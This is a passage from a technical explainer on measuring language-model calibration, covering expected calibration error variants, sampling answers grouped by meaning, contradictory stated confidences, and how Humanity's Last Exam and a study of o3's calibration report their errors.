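A is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off 1/|E|, and δ is the gap between the set's total probability under the model and under the training distribution. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling texts from both and comparing the shares above the cut-off. For questions with separate prompts, Kalai and colleagues use the probability of a response given its prompt, and the cut-off is one divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

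A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. If a model knows nothing about the person and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, every probability is below the cut-off, so A is empty and δ is zero. The model will still give a wrong date 364 times out of 365. The same reasoning applies to any model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible texts.

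Kalai and colleagues compare standards of calibration using a weather forecaster. The weakest standard requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. A stricter one also requires a match on the days when the forecast is above some threshold. The strictest, which is the usual definition of calibration, requires a match at each forecast value. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as weaker than ECE because it tests for a match above only one threshold.

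δ can be zero even when best-option ECE is 0.10, as in the earlier example where first choices with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.79 are right 81% and 89% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so the cut-off is 1/3 and only the first choices are above it. Across the two equal groups, their mean probability and accuracy are both 0.85.

The two measures are still related, because the probabilities for each question sum to one and an error of δ above the cut-off therefore implies an equal and opposite error below it. If a bin boundary lies at the cut-off, whole-set ECE with K options must be at least 2δ/K. A whole-set ECE of zero therefore means that δ is zero, but the reverse isn't true.

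The advantage of δ is that ordinary training tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. Suppose an evaluator multiplies every probability above the cut-off by s and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The loss then changes by

$$-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If the model gives the set a probability of 0.5 but the set makes up only 0.4 of the training distribution, the slope is 0.1, so a smaller s lowers the loss. Setting s to 2/3 reduces the set's probability under the model to 0.4. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ if training goes well.

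Kalai and colleagues use δ in a lower limit on the rate at which the model generates errors:

$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

V is the set of valid texts, and err_iiv is the error rate of a classifier that calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the classifier's test examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are random errors. If the model can't separate valid texts from errors, and there are far more possible errors than valid texts, it must either generate many errors or have a large δ. This argument needs calibration only at the classifier's cut-off.

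Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated. The plots cover many confidence levels, more than δ requires, but only for choices among four letters, so they are weaker evidence about δ for free text.

### Why tuning on the test set flatters a model

The word "optimal" refers to something different in each of the sources that use it:

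| Source | What is optimal | Data used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | The similarity cut-off with the highest F1 against human ratings | 210 summaries, separate from the calibration test |
| Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* | The confidence cut-off with the highest F1 for finding translation errors | The test set itself |
| Matsubara and colleagues | The bin boundaries with the smallest squared error | The evaluation data |
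| Kalai and colleagues | The lowest classification error over all cut-offs and all settings of a model's parameters | None, because it is a theoretical quantity |

None of these sources uses a threshold chosen to minimise ECE, so an "optimal threshold" reported next to an ECE figure may not have lowered the ECE, or even affected it.

Tuning a cut-off on the test set inflates the score, because the cut-off that scores best does so partly by chance. Suppose five cut-offs would all give 70% accuracy on unlimited data. On a test of 100 answers, each measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the five results were independent, the best would average about 75%. Results from different cut-offs on the same answers are usually correlated, so the real inflation is smaller than this but still present.

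In their translation study, Marashian and colleagues report results both for cut-offs tuned on separate data and for cut-offs tuned on the test set, so the two can be compared directly. They examined translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. Human annotators had marked the errors, so each token could be labelled right or wrong. For each language and model, the confidence cut-off was chosen on a development set of 100 translated passages, and the test set had 534. Tokens with confidence below the cut-off counted as predicted errors.

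The study compared token probability and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, with confidence that the model stated when asked. The model rated each word or token either with a number from 0 to 1 or on a six-step verbal scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". These are the averages over the five languages, with F1 measuring how well each method found the wrong tokens:

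| Model and source of confidence | F1, tuned on development set | F1, tuned on test set | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, token probability | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Aya, entropy | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Aya, number per word | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Aya, verbal scale per word | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Aya, number per token | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Aya, verbal scale per token | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Llama, token probability | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
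| Llama, entropy | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Llama, number per word | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Llama, verbal scale per word | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Llama, number per token | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Llama, verbal scale per token | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Tuning on the test set raised the average F1 by at most 0.02, but the scores were so low that this was sometimes more than a tenth of the score. Some individual results changed much more, such as the F1 of token probability for Aya's Japanese translations, which rose from 0.02 to 0.07. Random guessing scored 0.01 there, which suggests that about one token in a hundred was wrong. A development set of 100 passages would contain few errors to use in choosing a cut-off, so part of the difference may come from a poor initial choice.

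Marashian and colleagues describe the test-tuned results as an upper bound, since no other cut-off gives a higher F1 on the same test. They find the overall trends consistent between the two tuning methods, but the best source of confidence changed in three of the ten combinations of language and model. For Llama's Hindi translations, for example, the verbal scale per word led 0.15 to 0.13 with the development-set cut-off, while the number per word led 0.17 to 0.15 with the test-set cut-off.

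The ECE column has only one set of values because ECE uses the confidences directly, without the cut-off for errors. F1 with a tuned cut-off can hide severe miscalibration. With the cut-off tuned on development data, Aya's per-token numbers and its token probabilities both had an F1 of 0.12, but their ECEs were 0.48 and 0.15, respectively. If a model halved all its confidences, an evaluator could halve the cut-off and get the same F1, while the ECE might change greatly.

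Tuning the correctness cut-off to minimise ECE would do more damage, because it would change which answers count as correct to match the model's confidence. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, 80% of the first model's answers pass but only 60% of the second's, so their ECEs are 0 and 0.20. Lowering the second model's cut-off until 80% of its answers pass would reduce its ECE to 0, and both models would then appear perfectly calibrated even though the second was held to a lower standard.

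Such tuning can't always reduce ECE to zero when confidence varies. If half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.7, but both groups are equally likely to pass any cut-off, the ECE with a separate bin for each group is at least 0.10. Moving the cut-off can make average accuracy match average confidence, but the two groups will still have the same accuracy as each other.

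## What happens when there is no fixed list of answers?

Best-option and whole-set ECE both need a list of options with a probability for each, and open-ended questions don't have one. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model can write any text. An evaluator then has no list of option probabilities to rescale so that they sum to one, and no option count K to divide by in the whole-set formula.

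The probability of a text is a poor measure of the model's confidence in an answer, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "It's Canberra" 0.20, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.35. The most probable text is "Sydney", but the model answers Canberra 60% of the time.

A model's stated confidence applies to its answer, however the answer is worded. An evaluator can use stated confidences to compute an ECE similar to best-option ECE, except that the answer the model gave might not be the one it usually gives. The evaluator can't compute whole-answer-set ECE, because the model states no confidence for the other possible answers.

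### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The usual repair is to draw several answers at random, group them by meaning and use each group's share as its probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the quantity that these shares estimate:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

Here x is the question, z is a possible text, and B_x is the rule that assigns each text to a group. The probability of group k is the total probability of the texts in it, such as the 0.60 for Canberra.

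Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A best-option score includes only the 0.6, paired with a correct answer. A whole-set score also includes the 0.3 and the 0.1, each paired with a wrong answer.

ECE needs many questions, so suppose 100 questions all produce the same split. On 20 of them, none of the ten samples is right, which the last row of the table covers:

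| Group | Confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Best-option ECE is 0.15. The average gap over the three sampled groups is 0.067, and including the last row raises it to 0.10. Weighting each group by its share of the samples gives an error of 0.105. With a fixed list, overconfidence in some options always implies equal underconfidence in others. This no longer holds here if the last row is left out, because the missing right answers then belong to no group.

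The number of groups also varies from question to question. Ten samples form one group if they are all identical and ten if they are all different. A score that counts all groups equally therefore gives the most weight to questions on which the model is least consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues score only the largest group for each question.

Grouping can change the result as much as binning does, even when the model's answers stay the same. If two of the six Canberra answers are long and the software puts them in a separate group, the confidence in Canberra falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the software wrongly merges Canberra with Sydney, the confidence rises to 0.9.

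Some grouping methods have their own threshold. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) compares answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The first answer starts a group, and every other answer whose similarity to it reaches a cut-off joins. The first answer left over starts the next group, and this repeats until every answer is in a group. The groups can depend on the order of the answers. For example, if the cut-off is 0.8, and answer B has a similarity of 0.85 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.70, then all three share a group when B comes first, but C ends up alone when A comes first.

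Other evaluators extract a final number from each answer or ask a language model to group the answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, cite an accuracy of about 94% for language-model grouping on short factual questions, with wordy refusals causing most of the errors. Longer answers may be harder to group.

### Choosing an answer and measuring its share

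The share of the largest group tends to be too high, because chance helps decide which group is largest. Suppose a model has two possible answers to every question, each with a true probability of 0.5, and one of them is right. Among ten samples, the larger group averages a share of 0.62. The model is right half the time, so it looks overconfident by 0.12 although its true probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

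*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating the true probability of the model's most likely answer. Sem₁ picks the largest group and uses its share of the same samples. Sem₂ picks the largest group in one half of the samples and measures that group's share in the other half. In the example, the average of Sem₂ is exactly 0.5.

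Sem₂ has an error of its own. When the first half happens to favour the second most likely answer, Sem₂ measures that answer's lower probability. Let Δ be the difference between the two highest true probabilities, p their sum and n the number of samples used to pick the answer. With m = Δ/√(p/n), the average errors for close questions are approximately

$$\text{Sem}_1:\ +\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\,\bigl[\varphi(m)-m\,\Phi(-m)\bigr],\qquad \text{Sem}_2:\ -\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\;m\,\Phi(-m)$$

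where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. If the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and n is 25, Sem₁ is about 0.04 too high and Sem₂ about 0.03 too low. If they are 0.65 and 0.35, the errors are about 0.005 and 0.02, so Sem₁ is closer. The two errors are equal in size when m is about 0.61.

A lower ECE from Sem₂ is not always more accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that Sem₂ gives the lower ECE on close questions if the model is overconfident, but that for some of these questions this ECE is further from the true value. Random scatter can also distort the ECE. In the example with two equally likely answers, the Sem₂ share from ten fresh samples is sometimes 0.3 and sometimes 0.7, and the model is right half the time in both cases. With narrow bins, its ECE is also 0.12, even though its average confidence is correct. Averaging over several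 random splits, as Wang and colleagues do, can reduce this scatter.

They tested both estimators on three sets of open-ended questions: SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level ones, and PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. Each of five commercial models answered every question 50 times, and GPT-5.4 grouped the answers. Sem₁ used all 50 answers, and Sem₂ used random halves of 25. The models also stated a confidence with each answer. The ECEs use ten equal-width bins:

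| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Stated | Sem₁ | Sem₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| SimpleQA | Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| HLE | GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
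| HLE | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| HLE | Grok 4.20 | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HLE | Mistral Large | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| PopQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| PopQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
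| PopQA | Grok 4.20 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
| PopQA | Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

Sem₂ has a lower ECE than Sem₁ in all 15 rows, by 0.006 to 0.020, and the lowest ECE of the three methods in 12 rows. Stated confidence has the lowest ECE in the other three, though by only 0.001 for Mistral Large on PopQA. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 50, the two sampling estimates approached each other, one from above and the other from below, as their theory predicts.

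The errors are much larger than the differences between the two estimators. On SimpleQA, Claude's largest group had an average share of 0.835, but Claude was right only 48% of the time. Agreement measures how consistently a model answers, so it can be high even when the model gives the same wrong answer 50 times.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their framework outperforms stated confidence. The table supports this for confidence based on agreement, but when their software couldn't read a stated confidence, they counted it as 100%, which raises the ECE of stated confidence for an overconfident model. The result also doesn't show that sampling is a better way to evaluate calibration, because users who see the model's stated confidence need to know that its ECE is high.

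### Agreement and other sources of confidence in long answers

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, judge agreement more favourably. Their first experiment tested the probabilities of answer letters in up to 20 models on four multiple-choice sets. Their second tested 685,000 long answers from 12 models. For the second experiment, they report seven data sets in the main text but list eight in the appendix: five multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and the graduate-level science set GPQA, and three sets of calculations.

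In the first experiment, most instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also did this, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out. The experiment's published plots score only the top-ranked letter, so they show best-option calibration.

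The second experiment compared four sources of confidence on the same long answers:

- Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and bore no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Some reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly gpt-oss on hard questions.
- P(True), the self-check in which a model judges its own answer, was mostly close to 1 and told evaluators little about accuracy.
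- Claim-conditioned probability multiplies a confidence for each token, so it shrinks with length. An answer of 500 tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each gets 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The average answer had between 286 and 2,403 tokens, depending on the data set.
- Answer consistency, the share of ten samples that agree, was the only source that Müller and colleagues found well calibrated.

For multiple-choice questions, this experiment scores neither the best option alone nor a single distribution over all options. The model judges each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, ten times each, and every judgement counts as a prediction. If seven of the ten judgements accept an option and three reject it, the evaluator records seven predictions with confidence 0.7 and three with 0.3. (The printed formula leaves out the judgement itself and would give 6/9 and 2/9, but the listed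 values of 0.1 to 1.0 fit the simpler count.)

This scoring makes overconfidence look smaller, as whole-set ECE does. Suppose a model always accepts the same single option and is wrong on 30% of questions. Its best-option ECE would be 0.30. On each question it gets wrong, it still judges two of the four options correctly by rejecting them. Overall, 85% of its judgements are right, so the ECE is 0.15, which equals 2g/K for a gap g of 0.30 and K = 4 options.

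The main summary of the comparison is the correlation between the bins' confidence and accuracy, which is also not a calibration error. A model with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at confidences of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 has a perfect correlation but gaps of up to 0.5. A high correlation is also easy to get on yes-or-no judgements. If judgements backed by seven of ten samples are right 80% of the time, the opposing judgements, backed by the other three, must be right 20% of the time. Even if the majority is right 80% of the time whatever its size, so that its size gives no information about accuracy, the correlation over all ten confidence values is still about 0.9.

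Müller and colleagues also report ECE, show the full calibration plots, and apply all four methods to the same answers, so their ranking of the methods is more convincing than any single figure. The calculation tasks are the better evidence for open-ended answers, because the model must produce a number without seeing any options. But these tasks have short, checkable results, and Müller and colleagues warn that grouping is harder for fully open-ended answers.

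Much of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues comes from these differences. They asked hard factual questions, which models often got consistently wrong, and scored one answer per question. Agreement between answers can be the best available source of confidence scores and still greatly overstate how often a model is right.

### Confidences that add up to more than one

Matta and colleagues test whether a model's confidences in distinct answers to the same question add up to more than 1, which ECE does not check. They shouldn't, because only one of the answers can be right. Suppose that, after each sampled answer, the model states a confidence of 0.9 in Canberra, 0.8 in Sydney and 0.7 in Melbourne. The sum is 2.4, which is 1.4 above the limit.

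For each question, they average the confidence within each group of equivalent answers and add up the averages:

$$S(x)=\sum_j\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{y\in G_j}\hat c(x,y)$$

G_j is a group of sampled answers with the same meaning, and ĉ(x,y) is the confidence in answer y. The deviation, |S(x) − 1|, is how far the total confidence across distinct answers is from 1. On 1,500 SimpleQA questions with 16 samples each, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters had a mean deviation of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for the self-check. For comparison, a model that gives six distinct answers and is almost certain of each has a deviation of about 5.

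Best-option ECE can't detect this because it uses only one confidence per question. For example, two models might each give their first choice a confidence of 0.6 and be right 60% of the time. One model gives two other answers confidences of 0.3 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.6 each. Both models have a best-option ECE of zero, but the second model's confidences add up to 1.8, and its users could be told to trust three incompatible answers equally.

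The deviation grows with the number of distinct answers in the sample, so drawing more samples can raise it even if the model hasn't changed. Matta and colleagues also warn that some models mix fractions with percentages. A sum below 1 isn't necessarily a contradiction, since the rest of the probability may belong to answers the model didn't give. In a smaller test, Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.000 and a deviation of exactly 1.000. These figures fit a model that gave every answer a confidence of zero and was always wrong. Such a model is well calibrated, and its confidences don't contradict each other.

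Another possible objection is that the model produces each confidence after different reasoning, which might justify a different view each time. Matta and colleagues reply that a consistent speaker must still follow the rules of probability across separate conversations. The self-check result is stronger evidence on this point, because its prompt contains only the question and the proposed answer, and the sum is still far too high.

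Sampling shares always add up to 1, so they pass this test automatically. They also had the lowest calibration error on the same questions, with an RMS error of 0.251, against 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for the self-check. But they failed another test, on questions that need two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Confidence in the whole answer shouldn't exceed confidence in the second step once the first is given, but it did on 31% of questions. Some of these cases may be noise, because the standard deviation of a share based on 16 samples can be as high as 0.125.

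### Why shares of meaning might be calibrated

Language models are trained to predict tokens, and this training does not explicitly involve groups of answers with the same meaning, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the groups' probabilities may still become calibrated. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument about δ, a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. If the largest group has probability 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by scaling down the probability of every text in that group until the total is 0.6. Kalai and colleagues' argument covers only one cut-off, while Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the largest group's probability is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any confidence level, can lower the loss.

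The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds improvements that are easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy if the model can predict which group its answer will fall into before it starts writing. The theory thus has three conditions:

1. The model was trained to predict text with the usual cross-entropy loss, either in pretraining or in supervised fine-tuning on example answers.
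2. The questions resemble its training data. Questions about common misconceptions may fail this condition, because people often write the wrong answer.
3. The model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They drew 50 answers per question and measured the largest group's calibration with a smoothed version of ECE. Nearly all models without post-training, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration only a little, but further training on preferences between answers made it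 much worse.

Written-out reasoning also made calibration poor in mathematics, as the third condition suggests, because a model often can't predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. Models without post-training became underconfident. Their most common answer to school-level problems was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was much lower than its accuracy.

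To check the third condition more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models to predict the models' final answers from the question. Models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

Müller and colleagues present their results as an extension of this work, but the theory doesn't predict them. Their second experiment used only post-trained models that wrote out their reasoning, and the theory gives no guarantee for such models. The different measures may also explain part of the discrepancy. For example, if a model's most common answer has a share of 0.7 and is always right, and its other answers have a share of 0.3 and are always wrong, confidence and accuracy are perfectly correlated, but the model is underconfident by 0.30 in its most common answer.

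### Is sampling frequency a belief?

A model's samples vary because the software picks tokens at random, which isn't the same as the model being unsure about the world. Matta and colleagues accept this objection and get around it by assuming what they call sampling faithfulness. This requires that, at the temperature used in the test, the probability that the model produces an answer equals its degree of belief that the answer is right.

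The temperature matters because it controls how random the samples are. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model is unchanged, so the two sets of probabilities can't both be its beliefs. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5, while Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at 1, the temperature at which the argument about training loss applies.

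Training can also change the frequencies. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that instruction tuning makes a model's text less varied and its predictions of human text worse. Greater agreement after such training may therefore reflect a narrower style of answering rather than more knowledge.

ECE doesn't require the assumption that a model's sampling frequencies express its beliefs. An evaluator can treat the share of matching samples as a forecast and check how often it comes true. Someone does need that assumption to take a failed consistency test, such as the one with two-step questions, as proof that the model's beliefs are incoherent. The failure could equally mean that the sampling frequencies don't express its beliefs.

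## Does a lower calibration error show that one model is better calibrated than another?

A lower calibration error does not by itself show that one model is better calibrated than another. If two overconfident models assign the same confidence to their answers, the more accurate one gets the lower error. A model can also have an error of zero while assigning the same confidence to its right and wrong answers.

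### The minimum set by average confidence

Whatever the bins, ECE is at least as large as the difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy. Let w_m be the share of answers in bin m, and let g_m be the bin's mean confidence minus its accuracy. Weighting the bins by their shares recovers the averages over all answers, so the weighted gaps add up to mean confidence c̄ minus accuracy a. By the triangle inequality,

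$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m w_m|g_m|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_m w_m g_m\Bigr|=|\bar c-a|$$

The RMS error has the same minimum, because its square splits into two parts:

$$\text{RMS}^2=(\bar c-a)^2+\sum_m w_m\bigl(g_m-(\bar c-a)\bigr)^2$$

The second part is the variance of the gaps across bins. It is zero only if every bin has the same gap, and otherwise the RMS error is above the minimum. For the invented model with 100 answers, the minimum is 0.115, compared with an ECE of 0.135 and an RMS error of 0.154. (For whole-set ECE this minimum is always zero.)

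When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. If such a model's mean confidence stays at 90%, raising its accuracy from 10% to 30% lowers its ECE from 0.80 to 0.60, even if the model has become no better at judging its own answers.

This improvement is real on these questions, because the model's claims of 90% are less misleading than before. But there may be no improvement on easier questions, where the model might already have been right 90% of the time.

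### Constant and collapsed confidence

A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, and a developer can come close to this without seeing the test questions. Suppose a model is right half the time. The developer measures its accuracy on 1,000 questions, then makes the model report that figure as its confidence on every new question. On another 1,000 questions of the same difficulty, with all answers in one bin, the expected ECE is about 0.018. The AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

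A model that always reports 20% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a test where it is right 20% of the time, but has a calibration error of 77 percentage points on one where it is right 97% of the time. Testing on both easy and hard questions is therefore a simple way to detect constant confidence.

Recalibration can produce something close to a constant. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and extract an answer. They argue that ECE can reward giving every answer a similar, middling confidence, which doesn't help users find the wrong answers. Temperature scaling improved ECE but brought no significant gain on a measure they designed to detect this, MacroCE:

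$$\text{MacroCE}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\text{mean of }(1-c)\text{ over right answers}+\text{mean of }c\text{ over wrong answers}\Bigr]$$

Here c is the confidence in an answer. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores exactly 0.5, because the two means are then 1 − c and c, which average to 0.5.

For example, a model answers 200 true/false questions. It is right on 62% of the 100 questions where its confidence is 0.98, and on 58% of the 100 where its confidence is 0.88. A temperature of 8 divides the log-odds by 8, which changes the confidences to 0.62 and 0.56. The last row of the table replaces both confidences with 1 and 0, respectively.

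| Confidences | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 and 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Temperature scaling removes nearly all the ECE but leaves MacroCE unchanged. The rescaled confidences are more accurate as probabilities, but they are no more useful for identifying wrong answers.

The last row shows a weakness of MacroCE. The score always improves as confidence moves toward 1 for a group of answers that is right more often than average, or toward 0 for a group below average. MacroCE therefore gives its best score here to confidences of 1 and 0, although the answers with zero confidence are right 58% of the time. It detects collapsed confidences, but it can't replace a calibration measure. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, also warn against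 judging confidence methods by ECE alone.

### How Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and probably the best-known test for which a calibration error is published beside each model's accuracy. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 outside experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Nature* later published a version of the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

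The evaluation has four steps:

1. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer.
3. The same judge extracts the confidence. If the reply contains none, it records 100%.
4. A program sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into bins of a target size and computes the RMS calibration error.

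The program comes from earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the evaluators use its default settings. Phan and colleagues don't give the bin size in their paper. The result is similar to best-option calibration error, except that the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared.

The rule for missing confidences can change the calibration error a great deal. Suppose a model is right half the time and states a confidence of 50% on four fifths of the questions and none on the rest. The judge records 100% for the missing ones, which leaves a gap of 0.50 between confidence and accuracy on those questions. The ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.22, although every confidence the model stated was accurate. A high error may therefore arise partly because the model didn't follow the requested format.

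The way the organisers chose the questions also affects the error. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question with a short exact answer qualified for human review only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question qualified only if the models together did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed.

This filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look severely overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 500 candidate questions with 90% confidence and another 500 with 50% confidence. It gets 50 of the first group and 250 of the second wrong. If the organisers keep only the 300 questions it got wrong and the model repeats its answers, its accuracy is zero and its mean confidence is about 57%, so its ECE is 0.57.

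High calibration errors on HLE are therefore weak evidence about calibration on ordinary questions, especially for the models used to filter the questions. Newer models have an advantage over those models because the organisers didn't choose questions based on the newer models' wrong answers. This advantage is limited because models often get the same questions wrong.

### Did o3 know more about its own answers than o1?

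OpenAI's o3 had a much lower error on HLE than earlier models when it appeared in April 2025, and researchers at Scale AI asked whether its calibration had really improved. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, compared it with three other OpenAI models. These are their results in percentages, with the difference between confidence and accuracy added:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | RMS error |
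|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 |

The RMS error can't be lower than the difference in the fourth column, but all four published errors are. Rounding can explain this only for o3. If o1's mean confidence was at least 92.5 and its accuracy at most 8.05, its RMS error was at least 84.45, which rounds to 84, not 83. The errors for o4-mini and o3-mini are also too low for rounding to explain. No choice of bins can produce these three columns together in a complete calculation over the same answers.

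The shortfall is only one or two points, which is trivial compared with the 49-point difference between o3 and o1. It matters more when two models' scores are close, because the shortfall may differ between models.

The RMS error of 34 for o3 is also hard to reconcile with the accompanying description. Han and colleagues found that o3's confidences were spread almost evenly over the range and that accuracy had no strong visible relation to them, so the gap between confidence and accuracy should vary widely from bin to bin. But with a mean gap of about 34.7 points, an RMS error of 34 implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of at most about five points, even after allowing for rounding. If the confidences had a standard deviation of 20 points and accuracy were the same in every bin, the RMS error would be about 40.

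#### Random confidence as a baseline

Han and colleagues tested how useful the models' confidences were by replacing them with random numbers from 0 to 100 and keeping the answers unchanged. For o3, the error was 36 with random numbers and 34 with its own confidences. For the other models, random numbers gave much lower errors than the models' own confidences: 39 against 57 for o4-mini, 42 against 80 for o3-mini and 45 against 83 for o1.

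The expected error of this baseline follows from the formula for the RMS error. Random confidences have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, and accuracy is the same at every confidence level, so with narrow bins

$$\text{RMS}_{\text{random}}\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+(0.5-a)^2}$$

With the published accuracies, this gives baselines of about 41, 43, 47 and 51 for o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and o1. The published baselines are four to six points lower, which is too large a difference to be chance on a test of this size. Han and colleagues' conclusion still seems to hold. They found that o3 was not significantly better than random and that the other three were much worse, and those three are still much worse with the recalculated baselines. For o3, the complete error and the complete baseline may both be around 40.

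Beating random numbers is a low standard. If o3 had stated 50% confidence every time, its error would have been about 30, lower than both its actual error and the error from random numbers. Stating 20% every time would have reduced the error almost to zero.

#### The same models on easy questions

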